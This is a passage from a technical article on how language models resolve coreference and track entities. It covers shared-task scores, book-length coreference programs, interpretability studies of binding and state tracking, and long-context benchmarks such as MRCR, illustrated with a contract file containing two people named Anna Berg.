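The 2026 competition covered 27 datasets in 19 languages, and eight teams entered ten systems. The table gives CoNLL F1 for some of these systems, both averaged over all the datasets and for three collections of fiction. Novák and colleagues provided the baseline, an older encoder program that they retrain each year.

| System | Kind | All 27 | English LitBank | French LitBankFr | Dutch OpenBoek |
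|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorPipe, seven models | encoder | 77.1 | 85.3 | 82.5 | 74.7 |
| CorPipe, one large model | encoder | 76.2 | 83.7 | 81.5 | 73.1 |
| LatticeNLP | fine-tuned | 74.3 | 85.4 | 80.2 | 77.4 |
| UWB | fine-tuned | 73.8 | 84.6 | 60.5 | 66.1 |
| CorPipe, smaller model | encoder | 72.3 | 79.4 | 76.5 | 69.9 |
| PortNLP | fine-tuned | 68.7 | 78.4 | 54.9 | 72.9 |
| Baseline | encoder | 54.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 40.6 |
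| Claude Haiku 4.5 | prompted | 46.2 | 63.0 | 46.7 | 39.3 |

The winning entry averages the predictions of seven copies of CorPipe, which have about 42 billion parameters in total and ran on seven graphics processors. The extra six copies add less than a point, which doesn't justify the additional computation for most users. The smaller CorPipe model has only 580 million parameters but scores within two points of LatticeNLP, which is based on a model with 27 billion.

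Fine-tuned language models have nearly caught up with the winning system. The best one trailed the winner by 2.8 points in 2026, compared with almost 13 points in 2025, when it scored 63.0 and the winner scored 75.8. The two years aren't strictly comparable because the organisers added five datasets and changed others. The leading teams also moved to larger models, and LatticeNLP trained its model first on all the datasets together and then separately on each one, which was meant to teach it that dataset's annotation rules.

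### Annotation rules and understanding

Claude Haiku 4.5, a capable model from Anthropic, has the lowest score in the table, eight points below the baseline. It received detailed instructions and, for nearly every dataset, three annotated examples of up to 500 words each. The result may surprise someone who has seen such a model answer questions about a story. The detailed results suggest that much of the problem lies in matching the answer key.

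Haiku found only 54 per cent of the mentions in the keys on average, against 87 per cent for the winning system. An untagged mention counts against Haiku even if the model would have linked it to the right entity. Some of the missing mentions are pronouns that Spanish and Polish speakers often leave out because the verb ending makes the subject clear. The keys insert a placeholder where the pronoun would have been, and Haiku correctly resolved 3 per cent of these placeholders in Spanish and 4 per cent in Polish. English speakers rarely drop pronouns this way, and on English LitBank Haiku was only three points below the baseline.

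Results on two French datasets also suggest that the annotation rules affect Haiku's scores. LitBankFr consists mainly of novel excerpts from Democrat, an older collection, but marks only certain kinds of entity. Haiku scored 46.7 on LitBankFr and 20.7 on Democrat. The winning system, which had trained on both, scored 82.5 and 73.4. The test passages may differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but if Haiku simply couldn't follow French fiction, it should have done about equally badly on both.

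Faulty keys can also have a large effect on scores. After the 2026 competition, the organisers found that their conversion of a Latin dataset had lost some of the links between mentions. The baseline had scored 6.8 on the faulty version, and a preliminary run with the links restored scored 37.

Prompted models sometimes beat the baseline. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.7 against the baseline's 56.0. On Ancient Hebrew, where it marked almost exactly as many mentions as the answer key contains, it beat the winning encoder 80.2 to 69.8, but on one Czech dataset it lost 51.4 to 77.1. Novák and colleagues argued that year that language models may score low because so little is known about how to present the task to them. They also pointed out that CorPipe's developer had spent years tuning it to these datasets.

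A test that doesn't require tags can separate the two explanations better. IdentifyMe, a benchmark presented at the NAACL conference in 2025, marks one mention in a long story and has the model choose the right entity from a list. GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, answered 81.9 per cent of the questions correctly. This is fairly strong evidence that tagging scores understate what models can work out about a given mention. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the question supplies both the mention and the possible answers, whereas an agent reading the Halden file has to notice that there are two Anna Bergs.

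A score below the baseline is therefore a good reason not to use Haiku with this prompt for annotation, but it is weak evidence that Haiku confuses people and companies. Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o are also well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

### What the window carries forward

LatticeNLP and UWB finished half a point apart. Both teams fine-tuned Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, although UWB also used smaller models. When Novák and colleagues compared scores by entity range, UWB did slightly better on mid-range documents. The two scored about the same where the 95 per cent threshold lay between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. On the longest-range documents, LatticeNLP maintained its performance and scored highest of any system, while UWB's score dropped by roughly 15 points.

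LatticeNLP always works through a document six sentences at a time, and passes some of the text it has already tagged into the next request as context. UWB usually gives its model the whole document and has it write out the tagged version in one go. It switched to an overlapping sliding window on four datasets (LitBankFr, Democrat, OpenBoek and the Latin collection) to reduce computation. UWB trails LatticeNLP on all four, by 2.5 to 19.7 points, but leads by about 1.2 points on average on the other 23 datasets.

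This suggests that the moving window is the cause, but three of those four datasets also have the longest-range entities in the collection, so we can't tell from the scores how much is due to the window and how much to range. LatticeNLP's window is also small, holding only about 3,000 tokens. In either design, an entity that has dropped out of the visible text can return under a new number. LatticeNLP may do better because its model was trained to work in short steps on every dataset, but nobody has tested that explanation.

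The answer key for the French test set has 375 entities with more than one mention. LatticeNLP produced 422 such groups and UWB produced 545, which suggests that UWB more often split one character into several groups.

PortNLP produced 1,342, although its design includes a memory for this purpose. It reads 500 to 700 characters (around a hundred words) at a time, and its model also receives a limited amount of earlier output and a "scored entity registry". The program builds this registry as it reads, whereas a reviewer prepares the Halden file's registry in advance. It holds up to 30 active entities, each with a score based on how often and how recently the text has mentioned it. The score decays as the program reads on. During training, the team shuffled the entity numbers so that the model couldn't learn to associate a number with a particular kind of entity.

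The registry lets the model recognise a main character who hasn't appeared in the last few paragraphs. It has the same weakness as a small cache, because a firm mentioned once in session one will have a low score by session six. On long texts, PortNLP was far behind LatticeNLP on the French excerpts but beat UWB by almost seven points on the Dutch ones, so these results don't show whether the registry helps. Testing the same model with and without the registry would be more informative.

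### Scores on whole books

Most of the competition's texts are much shorter than a novel. Martinelli and colleagues tested programs on their three hand-annotated English books. They retrained all the programs on the 50 automatically annotated books, except for BookNLP, a popular toolkit for literary research that has no option for retraining.

In the table, "whole books" means a program read each book in full and the scorer compared its groups with the key for the entire book. "Scored in stretches" means the program read the whole book, but the scorer checked each 1,500-token stretch separately. "Read in stretches" means the program read at most 1,500 tokens at a time. Time and memory are for the whole-book run.

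| Program | Whole books | Scored in stretches | Read in stretches | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longdoc | 67.0 | 76.2 | 77.1 | 26 s | 5.8 GB |
| Maverick, adapted | 61.0 | 73.4 | 82.2 | 183 s | 12.8 GB |
| Dual cache | 52.5 | 75.2 | 77.3 | 473 s | 11.8 GB |
| BookNLP | 42.2 | 53.0 | 50.6 | 180 s | 6.9 GB |

Dual cache scores nearly as well as Longdoc within a stretch, but when links between stretches are also scored, its score falls by about 23 points and Longdoc's falls by nine. Dual cache most likely loses more because it discards characters and later starts new groups for them, while Longdoc keeps them all. Some of the fall also occurs because the CEAF-e metric is harsh on long texts.

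Maverick is the best of the four on short passages, but its local grouping gets worse by almost nine points when it processes the whole book. It then has to choose among the mentions of an entire novel, so there are many more plausible wrong answers.

Training on book annotations greatly improved the scores. Longdoc scored only 46.6 before it, and Maverick and Dual cache also improved by at least ten points. All three were trained on windows of up to 1,500 tokens, because training on complete books would have taken too much memory. They have therefore learned how characters are presented in fiction, but have not been trained to link mentions of a character that are 50 pages apart.

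The French results are similar. Bourgois and Poibeau tested their program on three complete novels, including *Manon Lescaut* and George Sand's *Indiana*, and it scored 59.0. The score rose to 65.2 when they supplied the correct mentions, so errors in finding mentions account for about six points of the loss, and most of the remaining errors are in the grouping. On excerpts of 2,000 tokens, also with the correct mentions, the program scored 79.6. When they cut their documents into samples of various lengths, scores fell as the samples grew, and much of the drop had already occurred at fairly short lengths. A program's score on a ten-page extract is therefore likely to overstate how well it will do on a longer file, even one much shorter than a novel.

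### Choosing a program for a long file

Of the programs above, Longdoc with the book training is the best starting point for a book-length English text with no list of entities, because it had the highest score on whole books and by far the lowest cost. For shorter documents, or for several languages, a single CorPipe model is a better choice. A fine-tuned language model makes sense for a team that can train on annotated examples of its own documents. When scoring that model, the team should include every output in which it altered the text, since leaving those out can hide a 30-point loss.

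All the book-length tests used fiction and scored only characters. Novelists usually give their main characters distinct names and mention them often. A buyer would need to test any of these programs on annotated contracts before relying on it for contracts.

If a file already has a registry, a safer method is to link names to it before looking for pronouns. The BookCoref pipeline does this with a character list, and it scored 13.5 points more than Longdoc on the same three books. For the Halden review, this would mean first matching each full name to C1, C2, P1 or P2, then using a coreference program only for expressions like "she" and "the company" within a few pages of a name. The result would depend on whether the linking step correctly distinguishes the two Anna Bergs.

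## How language models attach facts to entities in context

An agent needs to know that "she" means Anna Berg the director, and also which facts currently hold for her, such as which company she signs for and whether she has resigned. These facts can change several times within a file. Researchers study the ability to track them in small artificial worlds where every fact is known. With open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect and alter, they can also test how the model reaches its answer.

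### The box task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed the test that most later work builds on. A text describes the contents of seven boxes and then gives up to 12 operations, each of which puts an object into a box, removes one, or moves one to another box. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains the". Its answer is correct only if it names everything in the box and nothing else. Here is a smaller instance with three boxes:

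| After this sentence | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | key | map, coin | bell |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | key, watch | map, coin | bell |
| Remove the coin from Box 2 | key, watch | map | bell |
| Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2 | watch | map, key | bell |

The correct answer for Box 2 is the map and the key, but a model that copied the opening description would answer the map and the coin. For Box 3, copying gives the right answer because no operation affects that box. An average over all boxes can therefore hide a complete failure to follow the changes. Kim and Schuster found this problem in an earlier experiment. A small classifier seemed to read the contents of beakers from a model's internal numbers with 75 to 76 per cent accuracy, but only 12.4 per cent of the questions required following a change, and the classifier got 3.1 per cent of those right.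 Kim and Schuster therefore report accuracy by the number of operations that affect the box.

GPT-3 mostly repeated the opening description, but one GPT-3.5 model was still right in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations on the same box. The GPT-3.5 models were trained on a lot of code, and *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) supported the idea that training on code helps models track entities. These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the task.

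In one variant, which resembles the problem of the two Anna Bergs, the boxes hold similar objects, such as a big brain and a small brain. If the named box contains only one brain, it is called just "the brain", so the model has to know what is currently in the box to tell which brain is meant. Another variant moves "the contents" of a box without listing them. On both variants, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly towards that of informed guessing as the number of operations grew.

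### Binding identifiers and activation patching

*Binding* is a language model's internal link between an entity and its attributes. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its *activation*, and updates them at each layer. If a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the activations have to connect Bob with Thailand, not France.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a language model links a name to its attribute by adding the same marker, a *binding identifier*, to the activations of both. For example, if the context says that Bob lives in France, the activations for "Bob" and "France" get the same identifier. When a question asks where Bob lives, the model retrieves the country with Bob's identifier.

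They tested this with *activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on two texts, copies some activations from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes. If it changes as predicted, those activations help produce the answer. Patching gives stronger evidence than a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a fact from the activations, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

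The most direct test altered only the identifiers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two identifiers by averaging over many texts, then used that estimate to swap them in a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. The model answered 99 to 100 per cent of the questions correctly before the swap. Swapping the identifiers on the two countries reduced this to between 0 and 3 per cent, because the model gave each person the other's city. Swapping the identifiers on the two names had the same effect. Swapping both brought accuracy back to at least 97 per cent, as the theory predicts, because the identifiers on the names and countries matched again. Adding random numbers in place of the estimated difference had almost no effect on accuracy.

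Some identifiers are closer together than others, and the model has more trouble telling close ones apart. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model links names and attributes by another method, so identifiers don't explain every case.

### Position, name and pointer

Most early experiments used only two or three pairs, where a model can succeed by remembering that the answer is in, say, the second pair. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested whether this also works in longer lists, using a patching design in which each possible method gives a different answer.

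In their example, the original text has Ann loving ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second text has Joe loving ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copy the activation at the last token of the second text into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer reveals what that activation contained:

| What the copied activation holds | Name of the method | Answer in the original text |
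|---|---|---|
| "the second pair" | positional | jam |
| "the pair with Ann in it" | lexical | ale |
| a pointer to the word "pie" | reflexive | pie |

The *reflexive* method follows from the order in which models read. When a model processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it hasn't processed "tea" yet, so it can't store the drink with the name. To answer "Who loves tea?", it needs another way to retrieve "Tim".

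Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three methods in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When the text listed 20 groups of entities, position controlled the answer for groups at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the smallest model's answers, and many of the other answers came from a neighbouring group. The lexical and reflexive signals were sharper and partly compensated. A formula combining all three matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every group as equally likely. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also found that the numbers directing the model's attention contain separate traces of order and of the word in the question.

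These experiments gave every entity a different name, so they did not test how models handle two people who share one. In the Halden file, the lexical signal for "Anna Berg" fits two people equally well, so a model would have to use position or a nearby word like "auditor" to tell them apart. Position is least reliable in the middle of a long list, so a list of 20 signatories with two Anna Bergs near the middle would probably be a hard case.

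### Gathering facts at the last token

Binding explains how a model finds a fact that stays the same. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how models handle facts that change. A model might update an internal list of all the boxes after each operation, as in the table above, or it might wait until it is asked about a box and then collect whatever the text says about that box.

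The researchers studied Gemma 2 2B, CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B, and first trained probes on the activation at the last token before the answer. In CodeLlama, probes trained to predict which box held each object were right less than 30 per cent of the time for objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. Probes trained to predict only whether an object was in the box the question was about were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers also found no sign that the model worked through the operations one after another in successive layers. It seems to gather the relevant facts in parallel once it has identified which box the question is about.

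Adding an object is easy this way, because the model can bind it to the box much as it does with the opening contents. Removing one is harder, because the earlier sentence that put the coin in Box 2 is still there. The models attach a *remove tag* to the word "coin" in the sentence that removes it, which makes the coin a less likely answer. CodeLlama named the removed object again when the researchers erased the tag from that word, but not when they erased the equivalent signal at the box number. The tag that affects the answer therefore marks the coin as gone everywhere, not just from Box 2.

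The original box task can't reveal this weakness because each object is in only one box. Tang and colleagues designed three new tests of 300 texts each, in which removing an object everywhere gives the wrong answer. They then erased the tag in the failed cases and counted how many answers became correct. The repair figures are for whichever single layer worked best.

| Test | CodeLlama 13B: failed | Repaired | Llama 3.1 70B: failed | Repaired |
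|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3; the text removes "the hat" from Box 0; what is in Box 3? | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill; the text removes the one in Box 0; what is in Box 3? | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it into Box 0; what is in Box 0? | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The test with the hat is the least convincing because a reader might think the instruction is a mistake and remove the hat from Box 3, an ambiguity that the test with the pills doesn't have. The repair helps less with the peach because the model also has to work out that the peach was put back after it was removed, and erasing a tag doesn't show the order of those events. The 50 per cent for Llama is weak evidence, since a failure rate of 1 per cent leaves only about three texts to repair.

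The pills example is the worrying one for the Halden file. Suppose an instruction removes Anna Berg from the list of auditors, and the agent then has to list who can sign for Halden Metals AS. A model that attaches its remove tag to the name could leave out the director, who is also named Anna Berg. This would be an identity error even though no entry in the file mixes up the two women. Tang and colleagues tested models on objects in boxes, so it is still unknown whether this happens with people on lists.

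### Rebinding after a swap

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied a different operation in two of Google's Gemma models and two of Meta's Llama models, ranging from 3 to 12 billion parameters. For example, they tell a model that Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. They then say that the items in R and S are swapped, and ask what is in R.

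The model seems to keep the original pairs and store the swap as an instruction. When the question mentions Box R, it seems to switch to the identifier of Box S and retrieve the sock. In the patching experiments, information about the sock travelled to the answer directly from the sentence that first put it in Box S. Patching the end of the swap sentence also had a weaker effect than patching the last token before the answer. These results give little support to the idea that the model rewrites the link for Box R as soon as it reads about the swap.

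A small fraction of each model's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, is enough to pick the right object most of the time. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 heads did so 89 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the full model and 34 per cent for random sets of heads. In the other three models, the selected heads scored between 71 and 91 per cent, and the full models between 71 and 100.

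An attention head compares a *query*, which represents the information relevant to the current token, with a *key* from each earlier token. The Gemma and Llama families differ in how much the query and keys affect the result. In Gemma 2 9B, changing the identifier in the query redirected the head to the wrong pair, and changing the keys to match cancelled the effect. In the Llama models, changing the query had little effect, and the keys mattered most. A repair developed for one family may therefore fail in another.

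The main test used three boxes and one swap, and the researchers also checked how information flowed with more boxes and an irrelevant second swap. Like Tang and colleagues, they found that the model does most of the computation when it reaches the question, but their results don't show whether the method still works over a long chain of swaps.

### Human readers and natural stories

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*. They argued that the box task is more like running a program than reading, and that nobody had measured how well people do. They wrote short stories about someone tidying a room, with up to four objects and four places, and asked where one object ended up.

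The 48 participants had at most 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. They gave the right place 75.3 per cent of the time when they wrote the answer and 79.3 per cent when they chose from options. Their written answers fell from 87.2 per cent correct on the simplest stories to 65.0 per cent on the hardest ones they saw. The number of things to follow explained the drop, but how recently the story had mentioned the object made no clear difference. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to 100 per cent at every level of difficulty.

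In the Pythia family of open models, accuracy rose from 53.5 per cent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 per cent at 12 billion, and the 410-million-parameter model matched the human readers. Replacing the objects' names with invented words such as "rint" changed accuracy by no more than three points in any model, so the models were probably not guessing from where rings and keys usually go.

The comparison at 410 million parameters depends on how the models were scored. The researchers gave the Pythia models two continuations, one where the character later picks up the object from the right place and one where the character picks it up from a wrong place, and checked which the model rated as more probable. In some of the example pairs, the wrong place doesn't appear in the story, so a model could reject it without following the object. When Pythia models had to write the place themselves,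 they did no better than chance. The human average also excludes results below 50 per cent on a task, which raises it. The result for the 70B models is more secure because they had to write answers too.

### How both findings can hold

A model can answer questions about these stories correctly without keeping a running state. In every example story in the paper, the last move that mentions the object also names the place where it ends up, so the model only has to find that move when the question arrives. Tang and colleagues found that models do gather facts at the end. People have to answer from memory, so they might need to keep track as they read. Models can outperform them without doing this because they can consult every word of the story while answering.

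The two studies also use different kinds of questions. "Where is the key?" can be answered from one sentence, while "What is in Box 2?" may require combining facts from five sentences and excluding objects that have left the box. In the stories, no object is ever removed from the scene and no two objects share a name, so a remove tag that applies everywhere would cause no errors. High accuracy on the stories is good evidence that current models can follow a few distinct objects through a short text, but it doesn't show that they can handle the pills described by Tang and colleagues.

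### Which conditions produce errors

The kind of change matters a great deal. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) isolates its effect by varying the type of update in sequences of variable assignments while keeping the number of variables and the positions of the updates the same. If each update gives a variable a new value, the answer is the latest value. If an update adds to the old value or swaps two variables, the model also needs the earlier history, and one mistake can carry through to the end.

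Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well on plain replacements, but fell to chance level on additions and swaps once the inputs were between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens long. In a contract file, an amendment that states the new price in full is like a replacement. "The price rises by 3 per cent" is like an addition because it builds on the old value, and "the two companies exchange their delivery obligations" is a swap. An agent is safer with amendments that restate the result, although the benchmark used artificial sequences and its error rates won't carry over to contracts.

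Models have trouble telling similar entities apart when the text uses the same word for them, as with the two pills and the two brains. Most binding experiments give each entity a distinct name, so they probably understate how often models confuse entities that share a name.

Recall also gets harder as the number of entities grows, even if the facts about them don't change. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave open models of up to 12 billion parameters a list of names, each paired with one task, then asked for one person's task. They recorded the list length at which a model's recall fell below the midpoint between chance and its score on a single pair. This length ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the most the test could measure, with a median of 3 for older models and 16 for newer ones.

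Model size alone doesn't explain the range. Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters all lost track at 3 to 6 pairs, while Qwen2.5 with 3 billion reached 24. The same Pythia models did well on stories with no more than four objects, so their success there is weak evidence of how they would handle a file with dozens of people and firms.

### From small open models to frontier models

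Patching requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT-6. The largest model in the mechanism studies above has 72 billion parameters, and many of the detailed results come from models with 2 to 13 billion. Even within this range, models can behave very differently. CodeLlama 13B failed 62 per cent of the tests in which an object left and came back, while Llama 3.1 70B failed 1 per cent.

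In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found a similar gap between open and frontier models. They used sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks", and asked what Bob prepares. The word "food" completes facts about two people, since it is both what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes. Open models were close to chance, and GPT-4o also struggled, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly.

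Bogdan and Lindsey found that in Qwen3 32B, an open model, the activations for one entity also held information about the entity before it. The model used this information to answer questions about who came next in a list, but not questions about the earlier entity's traits. The frontier models may have learned to use such information more fully or may have found another method, and we can't tell which from their correct answers.

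Frontier agents can also write out intermediate steps, while Tang and colleagues had their models complete the sentence immediately. An agent that writes down the contents of each box after every operation only needs to look up the latest version, which Tang and colleagues suggest is why step-by-step writing helps. Frontier models still fail on long sequences of swaps, so the difficulty hasn't gone away, but these failures don't show that the models use a remove tag or fail for the same reason as CodeLlama.

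The failures of small models are still a useful source of tests, because the tests need only the model's answers. For the Halden review, an evaluator could put the two Anna Bergs on different lists, remove one of them, and ask who remains on the other list. Another test could have the director resign in one document and return in a later one, then ask who can sign.

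## What long-context benchmarks say about identity

A *long-context benchmark* is a set of questions about very long inputs, with known answers. Developers publish their scores to show that their models can use all the text they accept, but a high score on most of these tests is poor evidence that a model will keep the two Haldens apart. Many of the tests contain no second entity that a model could confuse with the first. The best-known one with "co-reference" in its name mainly measures whether a model can pick the right item from a series of similar ones.

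### What the tests require

| What the model has to do | Examples | Identity errors the test could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Find one planted fact | needle in a haystack | none, unless the text contains a rival |
| Tell near-identical items apart | MRCR | substitution |
| Follow changes | box task, variable updates | substitution, and conflation if two things share a name |
| Understand a whole book | ∞Bench, NoCha | conflation, split and substitution, mixed with other mistakes |

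In a *needle in a haystack* test, the evaluator hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, found the sentence at every position in inputs of up to a million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. A model taking this test only has to find the one passage that fits the question. The equivalent in the Halden review would be a file with only one person named Anna Berg.

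Questions that need two facts come closer to testing identity. In *HELM Long Context*, a leaderboard from Stanford, Mai and Attia give the example of a question about the address of the pub whose landlord is Mick Carter, a soap opera character. One document names his pub and another gives its address, so the model has to recognise that both are about the same pub. GPT-4.1 answered 70 per cent of the two-fact questions correctly, compared with 88 per cent of the one-fact questions. Choosing the wrong pub would be a substitution, but the filler documents come from a general collection and few are likely to describe another pub, so most of the 18-point gap could have other causes.

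The box task and the variable updates described in the previous section test whether a model can follow changes. A wrong answer is often an outdated fact about the right entity, so someone has to read the wrong answers before counting any of them as identity errors.

Questions about whole books can involve every kind of confusion between characters. ∞Bench includes multiple-choice questions on the plots of novels, and GPT-4.1 got 97 out of 100 right in Mai and Attia's test. The benchmark's designers changed the main characters' names so that models couldn't rely on having read the novel in training. In one sample, the Ramsays of *To the Lighthouse* have become the Bronwyns, and the painter Lily is now called Pete but is still referred to as "she". A model that relied on the usual gender of a name could mistake her for two people. But the scores don't isolate this kind of error, because a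 model may also get a question wrong by missing a plot point, or get it right by ruling out the other options. NoCha, which has true-or-false questions about books from 2023 and 2024, doesn't isolate it either.

None of these formats reveals genericization well, because the question or the answer options usually supply the names. A free summary could reveal it, but ∞Bench scores summaries by how much of their wording matches a reference.

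### How MRCR works

*MRCR* stands for multi-round co-reference resolution. Google researchers introduced the task in their 2024 report on Gemini 1.5, and it also appears in Michelangelo, another Google benchmark. OpenAI published its own version in 2025.

The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user repeatedly asks a model for short pieces of writing, such as a poem about tapirs or a blog post about rocks. One request appears two, four or eight times, and each reply to it is a different text, called a *needle*. Other requests are deliberately similar, such as a story about tapirs or a poem about frogs. At the end, the model under test has to reproduce one needle, such as the third poem about tapirs, with a random code in front of it.

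The scorer gives zero if the code is missing. Otherwise it uses SequenceMatcher, a standard tool in the Python programming language, to compare the response with the correct text:

similarity = 2 × M / T

M is the number of characters in the stretches that match, and T is the total number of characters in both texts.

Suppose a conversation contains three one-line poems about tapirs, with a story about tapirs and a poem about frogs in between. The second poem is "Tapirs swim at dusk" and the third is "Tapirs sleep at noon". The model has to write the code k7Qz followed by the second poem. If it writes the third instead, the matching stretches are "Tapirs s" and " at ", which total 12 characters including spaces. The two lines have 39 characters in all, so the score is 2 × 12/39, or 0.62.

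| Response | Similarity score | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| k7Qz and the second poem | 1.00 | 1 |
| k7Qz and the third poem | 0.62 | 0 |
| The second poem without the code | 0 | 0 |

Full-length poems would usually have less in common, but the wrong one still earns partial credit. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests run on 26 models, instead scores MRCR by exact match, so the wrong poem earns no credit.

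The score a model can get by guessing depends on the number of needles. With two, a model that finds both poems and picks one at random will score at least 50 per cent on average. OpenAI reported 57.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 with two needles at 128,000 tokens, which is not much better than random picking. GPT-4o scored 31.9 per cent, so it must often have failed in some other way, for example by omitting the code, returning an unrelated text or copying badly. A low MRCR score therefore doesn't prove that a model confused the needles with each other.

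### Order among similar items

The name is partly justified, because "the second poem about tapirs" refers to an earlier text that the model has to identify. But the task lacks most of what makes coreference difficult in a contract. The poem has no alias, no later pronoun refers to it, and facts about it aren't scattered through the conversation.

Coreference resolution connects different expressions for one thing, whereas in MRCR the same expression introduces several things, distinguished only by their order. A short program could solve MRCR by searching for the words of the request and counting to the right occurrence, but it would not help determine who "the Supplier" is. OpenAI notes that one pass through the input is enough in principle, and Mai and Attia call the task computationally simple.

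MRCR has some relevance to the Halden file because the two Anna Bergs also share an expression. However, the two women are distinguished by role and employer, not by which of them the file mentions first. MRCR more closely matches the task of an agent that has to reopen the third of five amendments with the same title, because the agent must use their order to find the right one.

MRCR mainly tests for substitution, one of the four identity errors. It can't reveal a split, since each poem appears only once and in one piece. Joining lines from two poems would be a kind of conflation, but MRCR would score it like any other copying mistake.

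A training experiment gives some support to this reading. In *TRAJLONG*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an open 14-billion-parameter model on different questions about records of agents' work. The version trained on questions that gave a topic and a position within a group of similar passages scored 21.6 on MRCR. A version trained to combine evidence from several documents scored 19.9, one trained to follow edits to files scored 19.4, and one with none of this training scored 16.6. Practice at finding items by position helped most, as one would expect if MRCR tests order, but its lead over the other two kinds of training was small, at about two points.

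### Scores by length, and the fall in early 2026

The table shows scores on MRCR v2, a later version of OpenAI's test. The figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are for eight needles and come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model.

| Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 (256K–512K tokens) | 96.3 (512K–1M) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 (256K–512K) | 73.8 (512K–1M) |
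| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 (256K) | 78.3 (1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 (256K) | 32.2 (1M) |

A model that found all eight needles but guessed among them would return the right one only an eighth of the time, so GPT-6 Astra is clearly not guessing. A score of 100 also means this test can no longer separate the strongest models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models, so it doesn't show how they compare. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents a successor to GPT-6 Astra.

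Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, and it beat Opus 4.6 on several key benchmarks, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Surprisingly, its MRCR score was 33 points lower than Opus 4.6's at 256,000 tokens and 46 points lower at a million. The blogger thezvi reports both models' scores at 256,000 tokens in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, a review of the model card, Anthropic's technical account of the model. devtake's *Claude Opus 4.7 is here, and the long-context benchmarks got worse* gives the same scores and adds those at a million tokens, but it wrongly describes MRCR v2 as Anthropic's own test.

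Huang and colleagues tested 26 models on inputs of up to a million tokens. Opus 4.6 ranked first over the full range of lengths and lost the smallest share of its score as the inputs grew. This suggests that the high starting point is real, but it doesn't confirm the size of the later drop.

thezvi suggests that Opus 4.6 got its score by using a very large thinking budget, meaning that it wrote a great deal of intermediate reasoning before answering. Opus 4.7 decides for itself how much to think and doesn't support a fixed budget. That would explain why a better model did worse, though nobody seems to have tested it by giving both models the same amount of thinking.

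Anthropic's response was mostly about the test. It kept MRCR in the published results for the sake of honesty but was already phasing it out, arguing that the test piles up distractors to trick a model, which isn't how people use long inputs. The company now prefers Graphwalks, in which a model traces connections through a network whose points are labeled with random codes. Graphwalks may be a better test of reasoning over long inputs, but it doesn't test how well a model tracks names any better, because each point has exactly one label, which is never shortened or replaced by "it".

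The objection to MRCR is fair for ordinary reading, but contract files naturally contain near-duplicates. The drop should matter more to a buyer whose file has five similar amendments than to one who mainly needs a model to follow people through a story. thezvi quotes someone who shows every new model the same unpublished story, in which characters lie to each other and are often confused. Opus 4.7 was the first to understand it consistently. This is one person's impression, and the story is only about 40,000 tokens long, but it suggests that a model can get better at following characters while getting worse at telling near-duplicates apart.

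If the thinking budget is the cause, an MRCR score describes a model at a particular effort setting. OpenAI reports its models' best scores at any effort setting. An agent that runs at a lower setting to save money may do considerably worse.

### Different tests under one name

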